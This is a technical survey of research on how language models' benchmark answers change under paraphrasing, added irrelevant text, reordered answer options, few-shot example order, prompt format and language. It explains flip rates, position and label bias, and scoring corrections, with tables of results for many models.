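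The formula also explains why flip rates depend so heavily on accuracy. When gains and losses balance, *al* equals (1 − *a*)*g*. A model with 10% accuracy that gains 2% of its other items must lose 18% of its correct answers to keep the same accuracy. At 90% accuracy, the gain rate must instead be nine times the loss rate. GPT-4.1 was roughly in this position on GSM8K, where it lost only 1.9% of its correct answers by majority and gained 22.4% of its wrong ones. A high loss rate in a weak model therefore doesn't mean that rewording changes more of its answers overall. GPT-4o lost nearly a third of its correct answers on SimpleQA and only a ninth on TruthfulQA, but in both cases the losses were about 6.3% of all items.

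Gains and losses in correct answers can also cancel out when the format of the evidence changes. *REEL* (2026) compares models' answers to questions about videos when they receive the evidence as frames and as written text. With text, the models lost correct answers on 13.5% of the items and gained them on 15.2%. Mean accuracy changed by less than two points, although 28.7% of the answers changed between right and wrong.

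### When rewording lowers the score

If the original wording is easier for a model than the paraphrases, rewording loses more correct answers than it gains, and average accuracy falls. This happened on GSM8K, where mean variant accuracy was 3.3 to 6.4 points below original accuracy for all 13 models. The majority label hides much of this drop. GPT-4.1 fell 4.3 points on the mean but only 0.4 points by majority, because most of its failures were on items where it still answered most of the paraphrases correctly.

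*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* reports a larger test with a similar result. The test used nearly 53,000 four-option questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU and ARC-Challenge. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each question, and 34 models answered all six wordings with the options in a fixed order. The researchers then assembled 1,000 random versions of each benchmark, using one of the six wordings for each question, and compared each model's score on the original benchmark with the middle half of its 1,000 scores. On MMLU, 28 models scored above this range with the original wording, five scored within it and one scored below it. If the original wording had been no easier than the others, about half of the models would still have fallen outside the range by chance, but with equal numbers above and below it. The 28-to-one split is strong evidence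 that the original wording was easier.

On benchmarks of this size the random versions differ little from one another, so even a small drop puts a model outside their range. A result outside the range is therefore not evidence that the original wording was much easier. The paper does not give an overall figure for the drop, but in its results the models' average accuracy is about 59% on the original wording and 54% on the paraphrases. This suggests a drop of around five points, although the two averages may not cover exactly the same questions.

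The ranking of the models hardly changed. The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings by checking every pair of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Tau was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so, ignoring ties, rewording reversed the order of fewer than one in twenty pairs of models. This supports using the benchmarks to separate strong models from weak ones. But the models' average scores ranged from 24% to 87%, so a drop of a few points shared by nearly all of them was unlikely to change the ranking much. A high tau is therefore weak evidence that two leading models a point or two apart would keep their order after rewording.

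Models may find the original wording easier because they saw it in training. The researchers looked for signs of this in the benchmarks' release dates, since older benchmarks have had more time to enter training data. More models did better with the original wording on older benchmarks, but the correlation was weak (−0.33), based on six benchmarks and not statistically significant. Faghih and colleagues point out that models often fail the original and succeed on a paraphrase, so memorisation cannot be the only cause of fragile answers. A model could still have memorised some items and be unstable on others for different reasons. Paraphrases that are less clear than the original would also lower scores.

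### Multiple-choice answers that changed

On average, the 34 models gave more than one answer on 15% to 30% of questions, but this range is probably too low for the models worth using. Six of the models scored between 22% and 27% on every benchmark, and their scores on each benchmark were within a point of one another, as we would expect if all six chose the same option number nearly every time, like the model that always answers "A". Such models lower the average. Assuming the six did this, leaving them out gives an average of about 18% to 36% for the other 28.

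Most changes were between two options. Depending on the benchmark, the models gave three different answers to between 1.6% and 4.8% of questions and four different answers to less than 1%. SciQ (school science questions) had the fewest questions with three different answers, and RACE (reading-comprehension questions from English exams) had the most. The researchers suggest that RACE questions are more complex and ambiguous. If so, part of the difference may come from questions whose options are hard to tell apart in any wording.

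While building the RoParQ benchmark, Choi made a stricter count for a single model. Llama-3.1-8B answered 10,274 of 31,610 questions (about a third) perfectly in some wordings but not in others. The share was 16% for ARC, 18% for MMLU, 30% for CommonsenseQA's everyday questions and 39% for MathQA's arithmetic problems. These shares don't isolate the effect of wording, because a wording counted as failed if the model erred in just one of eight orders of the answer options. A question with 24 responses could therefore enter the benchmark because of a single wrong answer.

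The other nine models answered only questions chosen in this way, so their results compare them on questions that were unstable for Llama-3.1-8B and don't measure how often they fail on ordinary ones. XParaCon is easier to interpret when converted back into the average standard deviation of accuracy across the three wordings. On general-knowledge questions, this was 0.22 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.10 for the much larger Llama-3.1-405B and 0.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. If a model gets a question right under every order in two wordings and wrong under every order in the third, the standard deviation for that question is 0.47. An average of 0.09 could therefore mean that Claude failed completely on one wording of about a fifth of the questions, or that it got one or two answers wrong on most of them.

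The gap between the two large models was wider on the mathematics questions. Claude's accuracy was 95.9% and Llama-3.1-405B's was 93.4%, but the average deviation was 0.03 for Claude and 0.07 for Llama. Claude may have been more consistent partly because it had written one of the two paraphrases of each question.

### Irrelevant text and the models of 2026

None of these three paraphrase studies tests a model released in 2026. The nearest evidence on newer models comes from adding irrelevant context without changing the question's wording. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed about 10,000 tokens of meaningless pseudo-words, such as "grfogdm" and "cfkywa", before each question. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting.

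They sampled 20 answers to each question without the extra text and 20 with it, two for each of ten different texts, and compared the shares of correct answers rather than relying on a single greedy answer. Δᵢ is the change in that share for item *i*. The average of Δᵢ is the change in accuracy, while the average of |Δᵢ|, which they call instability, counts gains and losses alike. A third measure is the average drop among the 10% of items whose share of correct answers fell most.

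Even if the extra text had no effect, random variation between samples would make the last two measures positive. An item that a model gets right half the time would show an average change of about 13 points between two sets of 20 answers. Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise by resampling the answers without extra text, and subtracted it. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, this reduced the measured instability from 4.6 to 2.4 points. The table gives corrected figures. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and the SimpleQA questions come from a revised version of that benchmark.

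| Model and benchmark | Accuracy without text | Change in accuracy | Instability | Drop in worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MMLU-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, SimpleQA | 41.8% | −5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3, GPQA | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

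Instability is the sum of gains and losses, and the change in accuracy is the difference between them, so gains and losses can be calculated from these two measures, though only approximately because of the noise correction. Gains and losses often cancel in these results, but not always. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro on MMLU-Pro, gains of about 2.5 points offset losses of about 2.3. On SimpleQA, the same model lost about 6.4 points and gained only 0.5, so its average accuracy clearly fell.

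The tenth of items that improved most and the tenth that declined most accounted for 88.3% of the total change. Many of these changes were too large to be explained by a slight nudge reversing a near-tie. On the tenth of MMLU-Pro items where GPT-5.4 declined most, its chance of answering correctly fell by an average of 26 points. To check that this drop didn't just reflect unlucky samples, the researchers also chose the worst items using half of the answers and measured the drop on the other half, which was 29 points. In one example, GPT-5.4 correctly named Liverpool as the runner-up in a Champions League group, but answered Napoli when pseudo-words were added before the question.

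The items that changed were different for each model. On MMLU-Pro, the changes had an average correlation of 0.00 between two models and 0.73 between two halves of the same model's answers. The changes are therefore repeatable but specific to each model. Three other models' ratings of how ambiguous each question was did not predict which of GPT-5.4's answers would change. Its own uncertainty did to some extent, since items that it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong without the extra text tended to change more, though in no predictable direction.

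Pseudo-words and paraphrases are different tests, so these figures don't measure how often correct answers survive rewording. They are still relevant to whether the paraphrase results for 2025 models are out of date, because GPT-4.1 appears in both studies. With irrelevant text, GPT-4.1's instability was 4.3 points on MMLU-Pro and 5.6 on GPQA. GPT-5.5's was lower, at 2.4 and 4.9, but GPT-5.4's was slightly higher than GPT-4.1's, at 4.6 and 6.2. Letting GPT-5.4 reason even a little before answering closed most of its gap with GPT-5.5, so a paraphrase test of newer models would have to report the reasoning setting as well as the model's name.

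## How often does reordering the options change the answer?

When Hanna and Feng rotated the answer options of MMLU questions, GPT-4.1 mini changed its answer on about a fifth of them and Llama-3.1-8B on more than half. Rotating the options doesn't reword the question, so a faulty paraphrase can't explain these changes.

In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Park and Lee (2026) give an example from Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. The model was asked which type of energy a radiator gives off, with heat, light, solar and electrical as the options. With heat at A, it correctly answered A. The researchers then rotated the options to put electrical, solar and light at A in turn, and the model answered A every time. In two of these three orders, it gave the option at A a probability of 0.56 and heat 0.44.

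### Position or label?

Researchers have proposed two reasons why reordering the options changes a model's answer. The model may tend to choose a position in the list, such as the first or the last, or a label, such as the letter A. Testing a single ordering cannot show which is responsible. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a question-answering system that chose D for 22 of 50 questions, but D was also the last option, so the tendency could have been toward either the letter or the position.

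Reordering alone also doesn't separate a preference for a letter from a preference for a position. Cyclic rotation moves each option down one place and the last option to the top, and repeating this gives four orders for four options. Full permutation uses all 24 orders. Both methods put every option at every position equally often, so they separate letter and position preferences from a preference for an option's content. But the first option is normally still labelled A after each move, so, as Ok and colleagues point out, a letter preference is also a position preference.

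To separate label bias from position bias, an evaluator has to change the labels and keep the positions fixed. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports such a test on legal questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option 9.2% of the time with the labels A to D, 9.8% with Cyrillic letters and 9.0% with digits. For Amazon's Nova Pro, the figures were 18.0%, 14.7% and 18.2%. If Claude were biased against the letter A, it should have chosen the first option more often when that letter was replaced. Its rate barely changed, so its bias seems to depend mainly on position. The test doesn't fully settle this, because a model might be biased against whichever label comes first in a series. Labelling the options out of order, with C at the top, would check for that.

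The cause also differs between models. *ABCD* (2026) uses nonsense questions, so knowledge can't guide the choice. Depending on the model, the answers followed an option's position, its label, the pattern of correct answers in the few-shot examples, or a combination of these.

Full permutation can reveal flips that rotation misses because it also changes which options are next to each other. A model could give the same answer under all four rotations and a different one when the list is reversed, since reversal is not a rotation. The flip rate over rotations is therefore a lower bound on the flip rate over all 24 orders. But full permutation needs many more model calls, 24,000 for 1,000 four-option questions compared with 4,000 for rotation. A single ten-option question needs 3,628,800 calls with full permutation and 10 with rotation.

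### Early findings

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT on five sets of questions. They measured the gap between the best and worst accuracy that reordering could produce if the person choosing the order knew the correct answers. The gap ranged from about 13 to 75 points. The smallest and largest gaps were both on a set of three-option logic puzzles, where GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 84.2% to 97.3% and InstructGPT's from 24.6% to 98.7%.

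The researchers appear to have chosen the best and worst order separately for each question, which makes the best score any-variant accuracy and the worst score strict accuracy. If so, whether InstructGPT answered correctly depended on the order for about three quarters of the puzzles. These gaps do not mean that shuffling a benchmark once could change a model's score by 75 points.

Guessing alone would produce a large gap. Suppose a model knows some of the answers and guesses the rest afresh in each of the six possible orders. GPT-4 scored 92.3% in the original order, which would imply a gap of about 10 points, not far below the 13 measured. InstructGPT scored 64.0%, which would imply a gap of about 49 points, well below the 74 measured, so guessing alone doesn't explain its result.

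Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjectured that an answer changes when the model is uncertain between its top two or three choices and their positions favour one of them. Their evidence was indirect because they had no access to the models' probabilities. The gap was larger where the models made more errors, and some of the affected questions had near-synonyms among the options, such as "overpriced" and "expensive". When asked whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, the models answered yes for over 94% of the affected questions. That figure means little without the corresponding one for unaffected questions, which they do not give alongside it.

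They also removed all but the two most likely options, and accuracy hardly changed. For GPT-4 on CommonsenseQA, it went from 84.3% to 84.2%. They took this as evidence of position bias, but accuracy would also hold steady if the models had rarely chosen the removed options in the first place.

According to Ok and colleagues, *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Chujie Zheng, Hao Zhou and colleagues, 2024) identified a model's prior preference for certain label tokens as a main cause of the bias, alongside position effects that varied with the model and task. The paper's correction, PriDe, estimates this preference by permuting the options of a few questions. On the remaining questions, it divides each letter's probability by the estimated preference for that letter. Removing the letters also reduced the bias but, as Hanna and Feng note, usually lowered accuracy.

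A different response was to change the scoring. MMBench, a benchmark of questions about images, uses a rule called CircularEval, which credits a question only if the model answers correctly under every rotation of the options. This is strict accuracy with the rotations as variants. It takes up to four calls per question, or fewer if the evaluator stops at the first wrong answer.

### Four models and their flip rates

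Hanna and Feng tested two proprietary models, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used 1,140 MMLU questions (20 from each subject) and all 1,172 test questions of ARC-Challenge. In the direct method, the model sees the question and options and replies with a letter. In the two-stage method, the model first writes an answer without seeing the options, then a second call to the same model matches that answer to an option.

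| Benchmark and model | Accuracy, direct | Flip rate, direct | RStd, direct (points) | Flip rate, two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 2.0 | 12.6% |
| MMLU, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 0.4 | 16.5% |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 2.3 | 31.8% |
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 5.6 | 49.4% |
| ARC-Challenge, GPT-4.1 mini | 95.8% | 6.1% | 0.2 | 5.9% |
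| ARC-Challenge, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.5% | 8.4% | 0.7 | 9.3% |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4% | 14.2% | 0.9 | 20.0% |
| ARC-Challenge, Llama-3.1-8B | 77.2% | 30.0% | 2.3 | 36.3% |

The direct figures limit the strict accuracy that CircularEval would report. Every originally correct answer that fails under some rotation belongs to a flipped question, so strict accuracy is at least the original accuracy minus the flip rate. It is at most 100% minus the flip rate. On MMLU, strict accuracy would be between about 62% and 80% for GPT-4.1 mini, and between about 4% and 45% for Llama.

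Reordering may not have caused all of the answer changes. The researchers set the temperature to zero, but a hosted model can still answer the same prompt differently each time, and they repeated identical prompts for only 100 questions per benchmark.

Each model wrote its first-stage answer once, before seeing the options, and the researchers reused that answer for every rotation, so all of the two-stage flips arose in the matching. GPT-4.1 mini matched its own answer to different options in different rotations on 12.6% of MMLU questions. These flips probably happen because an answer written without the options often fits none of them exactly or fits more than one. On ARC-Challenge, the two open-weight models were less stable with the two-stage method than with direct answering.

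Asking models to reason step by step before giving a letter helped some more than others. On MMLU, it cut GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate by 7.2 points and raised its accuracy by 7.3. Qwen's flip rate rose by 2.5 points and its accuracy by only 1.0. In two other methods, the model saw the options and replied in text. Either the model itself or a text-similarity program then matched the reply to an option. These methods gave flip rates of 16% to 54% on MMLU, close to the rates when models answered directly.

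Having the models rate each option separately removes the effect of order, but it lowered accuracy in five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. The models often gave their top score to more than one option. For Qwen and Llama, the way a program broke these ties determined whether the answer was correct on about a fifth of MMLU questions.

Asking for reasoning under all four rotations and taking a majority vote was the most accurate method in seven of the eight combinations. Compared with reasoning in one order, it quadrupled the number of calls and raised MMLU accuracy from 65.6% to 70.7% for Llama and from 86.8% to 90.3% for Claude. Accuracy barely changed for GPT-4.1 mini (89.1% and 89.0%).

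### How Llama's positions balanced while its answers kept changing

A result from Ok and colleagues explains how reasoning could cut Llama's RStd on MMLU from 5.56 to 0.81 points while its flip rate stayed near 54%. When every option visits every position equally often, a question that doesn't flip is either right at all positions or wrong at all of them, so it adds the same amount to the recall at each position. Only flipped questions can make recall uneven. If *h*ₚ is the recall at position *p* among flipped questions alone, then

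RStd = flip rate × standard deviation of *h*ₚ

Dividing Llama's RStd by its flip rate gives a standard deviation of about 10 points without reasoning and 1.5 points with it. RStd therefore fell almost entirely because the flipped questions were spread more evenly over the positions. Without reasoning, Llama did noticeably better on these questions when the correct option was in certain positions. With reasoning, it did about equally well at each position, but a similar share of its answers still changed with the order.

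The same pattern appears without any change of method. On MMLU, Claude Haiku 4.5's RStd was only a fifth of GPT-4.1 mini's, yet its flip rate was slightly higher.

### What flips depend on

Ok and colleagues applied rotation to 41 open-weight models from seven families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used 12 benchmarks but did not test every model on every one. They took the most probable option letter as the model's answer.

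The flip rate fell steeply as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. Part of this is arithmetic, because a flipped question must have at least one wrong answer. With *K* options and a mean accuracy *A* over the rotations,

flip rate ≤ *K*(1 − *A*)

With four options, a model with 95% accuracy can flip its answer on at most 20% of questions when the options are reordered, while a model below 75% accuracy can flip on any number of them. But the correlation between accuracy and flip rate persisted where this limit had no effect, and also when the researchers measured accuracy and flip rate on different questions.

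Answers also flipped more often when the model was uncertain. The evidence for this is much better than in 2023 because the researchers could read the models' probabilities. They measured the gap between the two most probable letters in the original order. In a random pair of one flipped and one stable question, the flipped question has the smaller gap about 85% of the time. The figure is about 70% when the stable question is one the model gets wrong in every order, so uncertainty predicts flips even when the stable answers are wrong. This supports the first half of Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's conjecture, although it doesn't prove that uncertainty causes the flips.

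A simple model shows how uncertainty and a letter preference could combine to change an answer. Suppose a language model picks the option with the highest total *s* + *b*, where *s* is a score for the option's content and *b* is a bonus for its letter. If the top two options would have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 without the bonus, their content scores differ by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. A bonus of 0.5 for the letter A is then enough for the second option to win whenever it is listed as A. If the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, the difference would be about 2.2, and the same bonus would not change the answer.

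If the bonuses were the same for every question, subtracting them should stop the flips. PriDe divides each probability by the estimated preference, which is the same as subtracting an estimated bonus from the score. In Ok and colleagues' tests, this cut the average RStd from 6.4 to 3.6 points but barely changed the average flip rate. Either the estimated bonuses were inaccurate or the models' preferences varied between questions, and the study doesn't show which. A general preference for certain letters seems to affect which letters models switch to much more than how often they switch.

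Another correction is to ask each question with its options in a given order and then reversed, multiply each option's two probabilities, and pick the option with the largest product. It cut RStd by the same amount as PriDe, but it also removed about a third of the flips, partly by consistently choosing wrong answers. Rotating the options changed which model ranked higher on a benchmark in 15.4% of pairs, both without correction and with PriDe, but in 10.6% with the reversal method.

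### The ceiling effect

Position bias is hard to detect in a model that gets nearly every question right, because there are few errors in which to look for a pattern. In *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, Tamba (2026) tested GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 on five MMLU subjects, using every order of the options and a total of 24,000 calls. He could detect position bias statistically only where a model's base accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%.

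The upper limit follows from the sample size. At 24 orders per question, 24,000 calls cover 250 questions for each model, or 50 per subject if Tamba divided them evenly. At 98% accuracy, 50 questions would produce only 24 wrong answers out of 1,200. These could all come from a few questions, so even a strong tendency to err towards one position would be hard to distinguish from chance. Tamba concludes that position bias in leading models can't be measured on standard MMLU, though it may still exist.

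The lower limit is less certain. Tamba attributes it to weak models struggling with the questions, which hides any differences between subjects, but bias can be visible below 60%. In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) gave 1,200 questions in eight option orders to Qwen3-0.6B, whose accuracy was 49.4%. About 15% of its answers would have had to move to another letter to spread them evenly. The figure was 7% for Qwen3-1.7B, whose accuracy of 67.4% falls inside Tamba's range. The limits probably depend on the models and the number of questions as well as on accuracy.

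They also apply only to a systematic preference for some positions, and a model's answers can change often without one. In the same test, 77% of the smaller model's answers and 55% of the larger model's changed in at least one ordering of the options.

Leading models can flip more often on harder benchmarks. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, tested 18 models in May 2026 with questions from MMLU-Pro, CommonsenseQA and MathVision, which contains mathematics problems with images. They asked each question in six random option orders and counted it as flipped if the content of the chosen option changed at least once. The flip rate was 9% for ChatGPT 5.5, 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 13% for Claude Opus 4.7, all with reasoning switched on. The smallest open-weight model, Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B, flipped on 79% of questions.

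The 9% and 13% figures for ChatGPT and Claude include an unknown amount of random variation. Paruchuri and colleagues could not set the temperature to zero in either interface, and they did not measure how often the answers changed when the order stayed the same. They did measure this for two Gemini models by repeating the same order six times, and reordering caused substantially more changes than repetition did.

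Comparing only two orders gives lower rates. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that shuffling the options once in questions from the American law school admission test changed the result on 0.5% to 6.2% of items for leading models and 25% to 30% for small ones. Gains and losses were about equal, which the paper takes as a sign that the small models were responding at random rather than to position. But a model with a strong position preference would also gain about as many correct answers as it lost, because a random shuffle moves the correct option towards a favoured position about as often as away from it.

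## What do example order, prompt format and language change?

Evaluators can reorder the solved examples in a few-shot prompt as well as the answer options, and early language models were very sensitive to the order of these examples. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) showed a small version of OpenAI's GPT-3 four film-review sentences labelled "positive" or "negative" and asked it to label new ones. Its accuracy ranged from 54.3%, little better than chance, to 93.4%, depending on the order of the examples.

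### How example order shifts an answer

GPT-3 tended to repeat labels from the examples meant to show it the task. It favoured labels that appeared often or near the end of the prompt, and position could matter more than frequency. When three positive examples came before a single negative one, GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of new sentences negative. When given four examples of factual questions, it repeated the last example's answer 16.1 percentage points more often than was correct, compared with 8.5 points for the first.

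This tendency pushes the model's probabilities in the same direction whatever the question. Zhao and colleagues measured it by replacing the new sentence with "N/A", which has no sentiment. GPT-3 should have given each label 50%, but after one pair of examples it gave "positive" 61.8%. Their correction divides each label's probability by its probability for "N/A" and picks the label with the larger result. A sentence that GPT-3 rated 60% positive gets 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so its label becomes negative. The order of the examples can therefore flip many answers at once even if the model separates positive from negative sentences well. With one prompt, GPT-3 would have been 94% accurate if the cut-off for "positive" had been 68% instead of 50%.

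Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of four examples on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Most of the orders that performed badly led the models to predict some labels far more often than others, as a general bias towards one label would. But correcting for this bias left much of the variation between orders in place, so the bias is only part of the explanation.

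No example order worked well for every model. One that gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 gave 51.6% with the next size down, and the scores of the 24 orders on two sizes of GPT-3 had a rank correlation of only 0.05. Accuracy varied less with larger models on some tasks. On film reviews, its standard deviation across example sets and orders was 10.7 points for the small GPT-3 and 0.6 for the largest. The largest still had a standard deviation of 7.3 points when classifying sentences as subjective or objective.

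### Does the order of examples still matter?

*Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found smaller effects in 15 newer models. Fourteen were open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5 family. The researchers put each of ten sets of examples in ten orders and scored every combination on 500 questions per benchmark. When they reordered the examples, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 3.6 points, depending on the model, with an average of 2.0. When they replaced the examples, the average was 2.3, so the order mattered nearly as much as the choice of examples. GPT-5 nano's standard deviation from reordering was 2.3 points, higher than for 11 of the 14 open-weight models.

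Total accuracy can vary little across example orders even when many answers are fragile. Suppose 100 of 500 answers depend on the order of the examples, and each independently has a 50% chance of being right. The number of correct answers then has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, or one percentage point of accuracy.

The same arithmetic suggests that some orders are better than others. To produce a spread of 2.0 points through independent changes, about 400 of the 500 answers would each have to have a 50% chance of being correct, which is implausible for most of these models. More probably, some orders improve or worsen many answers together. Li and colleagues' other results support this. On classification tasks, they used separate questions to pick the best of 16 to 32 orders, and it reached over 98% of the accuracy of the order that was best on the test questions. The average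 order did clearly worse. But an order that was good for GSM8K was no better than average for MATH, and vice versa.

The effect of order also depends on what the examples contain. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) used prompts with up to 128 examples. They report that order mattered less as they added classification examples, which contain only an input and a label, but more as they added examples with worked reasoning. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy, in points, over five random orders when they repeated the experiment with new examples.

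| Model and type of problem | 16 examples | 32 examples | 64 examples | 90 or 128 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | 3.6 | 8.1 | 6.4 | 6.3 |

These figures are weak evidence that the effect grows with the number of examples. Only Qwen2.5-14B shows a steady rise, and a standard deviation estimated from five orders can easily be wrong by a factor of two. The difference between models is much clearer. Llama-3.1-8B, which solved only 22% to 33% of the geometry problems on average, was several times more sensitive to order than the others.

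Chung and colleagues also devised an example order in which the subject matter changes gradually from one example to the next. It raised accuracy by up to 5.4 points on one mathematics task, and they report that it helped OpenAI's GPT-5.2, mainly on geometry and on questions about detective novels. So example order still affected some models released in 2025, though by much less than the 39 points between GPT-3's best and worst orders. Neither study tests the leading models of late 2026.

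### Format, and what SCORE measured

Even without examples, a prompt's layout and instructions can change a model's answers. Zhao and colleagues had already found that GPT-3's accuracy on film reviews depended on whether the prompt looked like a list of questions and answers, a conversation or a web page. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed details such as separators and spacing, and reported differences of up to 76 accuracy points for Llama-2-13B. This maximum is a poor guide to the typical effect. Some format effects also come from scoring programs that fail to recognise a correct answer in an unexpected layout.

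In *SCORE*, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) set out to measure ordinary variation instead of the worst case. They gave nine open-weight models questions from MMLU-Pro, MATH and AGIEval, which draws on exams such as the American SAT and LSAT. None of the prompts contained solved examples. When asked whose portrait was on the $500 bill, Llama-3.1 70B chose William McKinley, the correct answer, with one set of instructions and Benjamin Franklin with another.

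SCORE has three parts:

- The prompt test puts each question into ten different sets of instructions.
- The option-order test, used for multiple-choice questions, places every correct answer at A, then every correct answer at B, and so on.
- The sampling test keeps the prompt fixed and draws five answers at a temperature of 0.7.

For each part, the researchers report the lowest and highest accuracy and a consistency rate (the share of answer pairs that match, as in ParaRel). The table shows results for MMLU-Pro.

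| Model | Accuracy range, prompts | Consistency, prompts | Accuracy range, option order | Consistency, option order | Consistency, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 405B | 69.5–73.9% | 79.8% | 70.5–75.3% | 83.1% | 83.3% |
| Mistral Large 123B | 49.9–68.5% | 70.2% | 65.0–69.1% | 79.1% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 54.8–68.3% | 72.0% | 63.7–69.9% | 76.6% | 74.8% |
| Qwen-2 72B | 52.5–65.2% | 72.2% | 59.2–68.7% | 76.2% | 86.9% |
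| Llama-3.1 8B | 33.3–48.6% | 47.9% | 41.1–51.6% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| Qwen-2 7B | 34.6–44.8% | 49.1% | 38.5–52.2% | 65.9% | 92.5% |

Much of the range in the prompt test comes from one prompt, which told the model to reply with only a single letter but also to conclude with a full sentence. Nalbandyan and colleagues call the resulting drop "a curious phenomenon" and leave this prompt out of their main analysis. It probably discouraged the models from reasoning before they answered, whereas some of the other prompts told them to think step by step. The prompt test therefore varies both the format of the instructions and how much the models reason, so its ranges overstate the effect of format alone.

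The option-order ranges are much wider than an ordinary shuffle would produce, because a shuffle mixes the positions of the correct answers. Here, every correct answer sits at the same letter, so each score is the model's recall at one position, and the range is the gap between its best and worst positions. Nalbandyan and colleagues point out that Llama-3.1 405B could appear to lead the 70B model by one point or by about twelve, but this would require giving the two models different option orders.

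It is hard to tell from a consistency rate how many questions have unstable answers. Ten prompts give 45 pairs of answers per question, and if one answer differs from nine identical ones, nine of those pairs, or 20%, disagree. Llama-3.1 405B's rate of 79.8% could therefore mean that nearly every question got one odd answer, or that about a fifth of the questions got ten different answers and the rest got the same answer every time.

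In the sampling test, asking the two larger Llama models the same question again at a temperature of 0.7 changed their answers about as often as reordering the options did. Qwen-2 7B's answers hardly varied between samples but often changed with the prompt, so repeating one prompt would have made the model look far more stable than it was.

Answers can vary across prompts even when accuracy barely changes. Mistral Large's accuracy on MATH stayed between 69.7% and 72.0% across the ten prompts, with a mean of 70.9%, but the model gave equivalent answers to at least eight of the ten prompts on only 60% of the problems. Even if all of those answers were correct, they would contribute at most 60 points to the mean, so the other problems must contribute at least 10.9. At most seven of the ten answers to each of those other problems can be correct, so the model answered at least 10.9/0.7, or about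 16%, of all the problems correctly with some prompts and incorrectly with at least three.

### Why equal accuracy is not agreement between languages

Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions in English and Swahili and gets 70 right in each language. The number it gets right in both could be anywhere from 40 to 70. Equal accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that someone who asks in Swahili will get the same answer as someone who asks in English.

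Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, introduced a measure called RankC to separate agreement from accuracy. For each fact, the model ranks the same *n* candidate answers in both languages. Let P@*j* be the share of the top *j* candidates that the two rankings have in common. The score for one fact is

Σⱼ *w*ⱼ P@*j*, where *w*ⱼ = e⁻ʲ / Σₖ e⁻ᵏ

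and RankC is the average over all facts. The weights fall quickly, so the top of the ranking matters most. With four candidates they are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03.

Suppose the candidates for the capital of Canada are Ottawa, Toronto, Montreal and Vancouver. If the model ranks them in that order in English but puts Toronto above Ottawa in French, P@1 is 0 and P@2, P@3 and P@4 are 1, so RankC is 0.36. If the French ranking instead swaps only Toronto and Montreal, P@2 is one half, the other three are 1, and RankC is 0.88. Two random rankings would score 0.38 on average with four candidates and about 0.16 with ten, so a RankC value is hard to interpret without the number of candidates.

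Qi and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate in most languages but no more consistent between them. They also edited a small number of facts in English, and the changes carried over only to languages that had a high RankC score with English. This suggests that RankC reflects how far a model shares its knowledge between languages.

### Ignorance or mistranslation?

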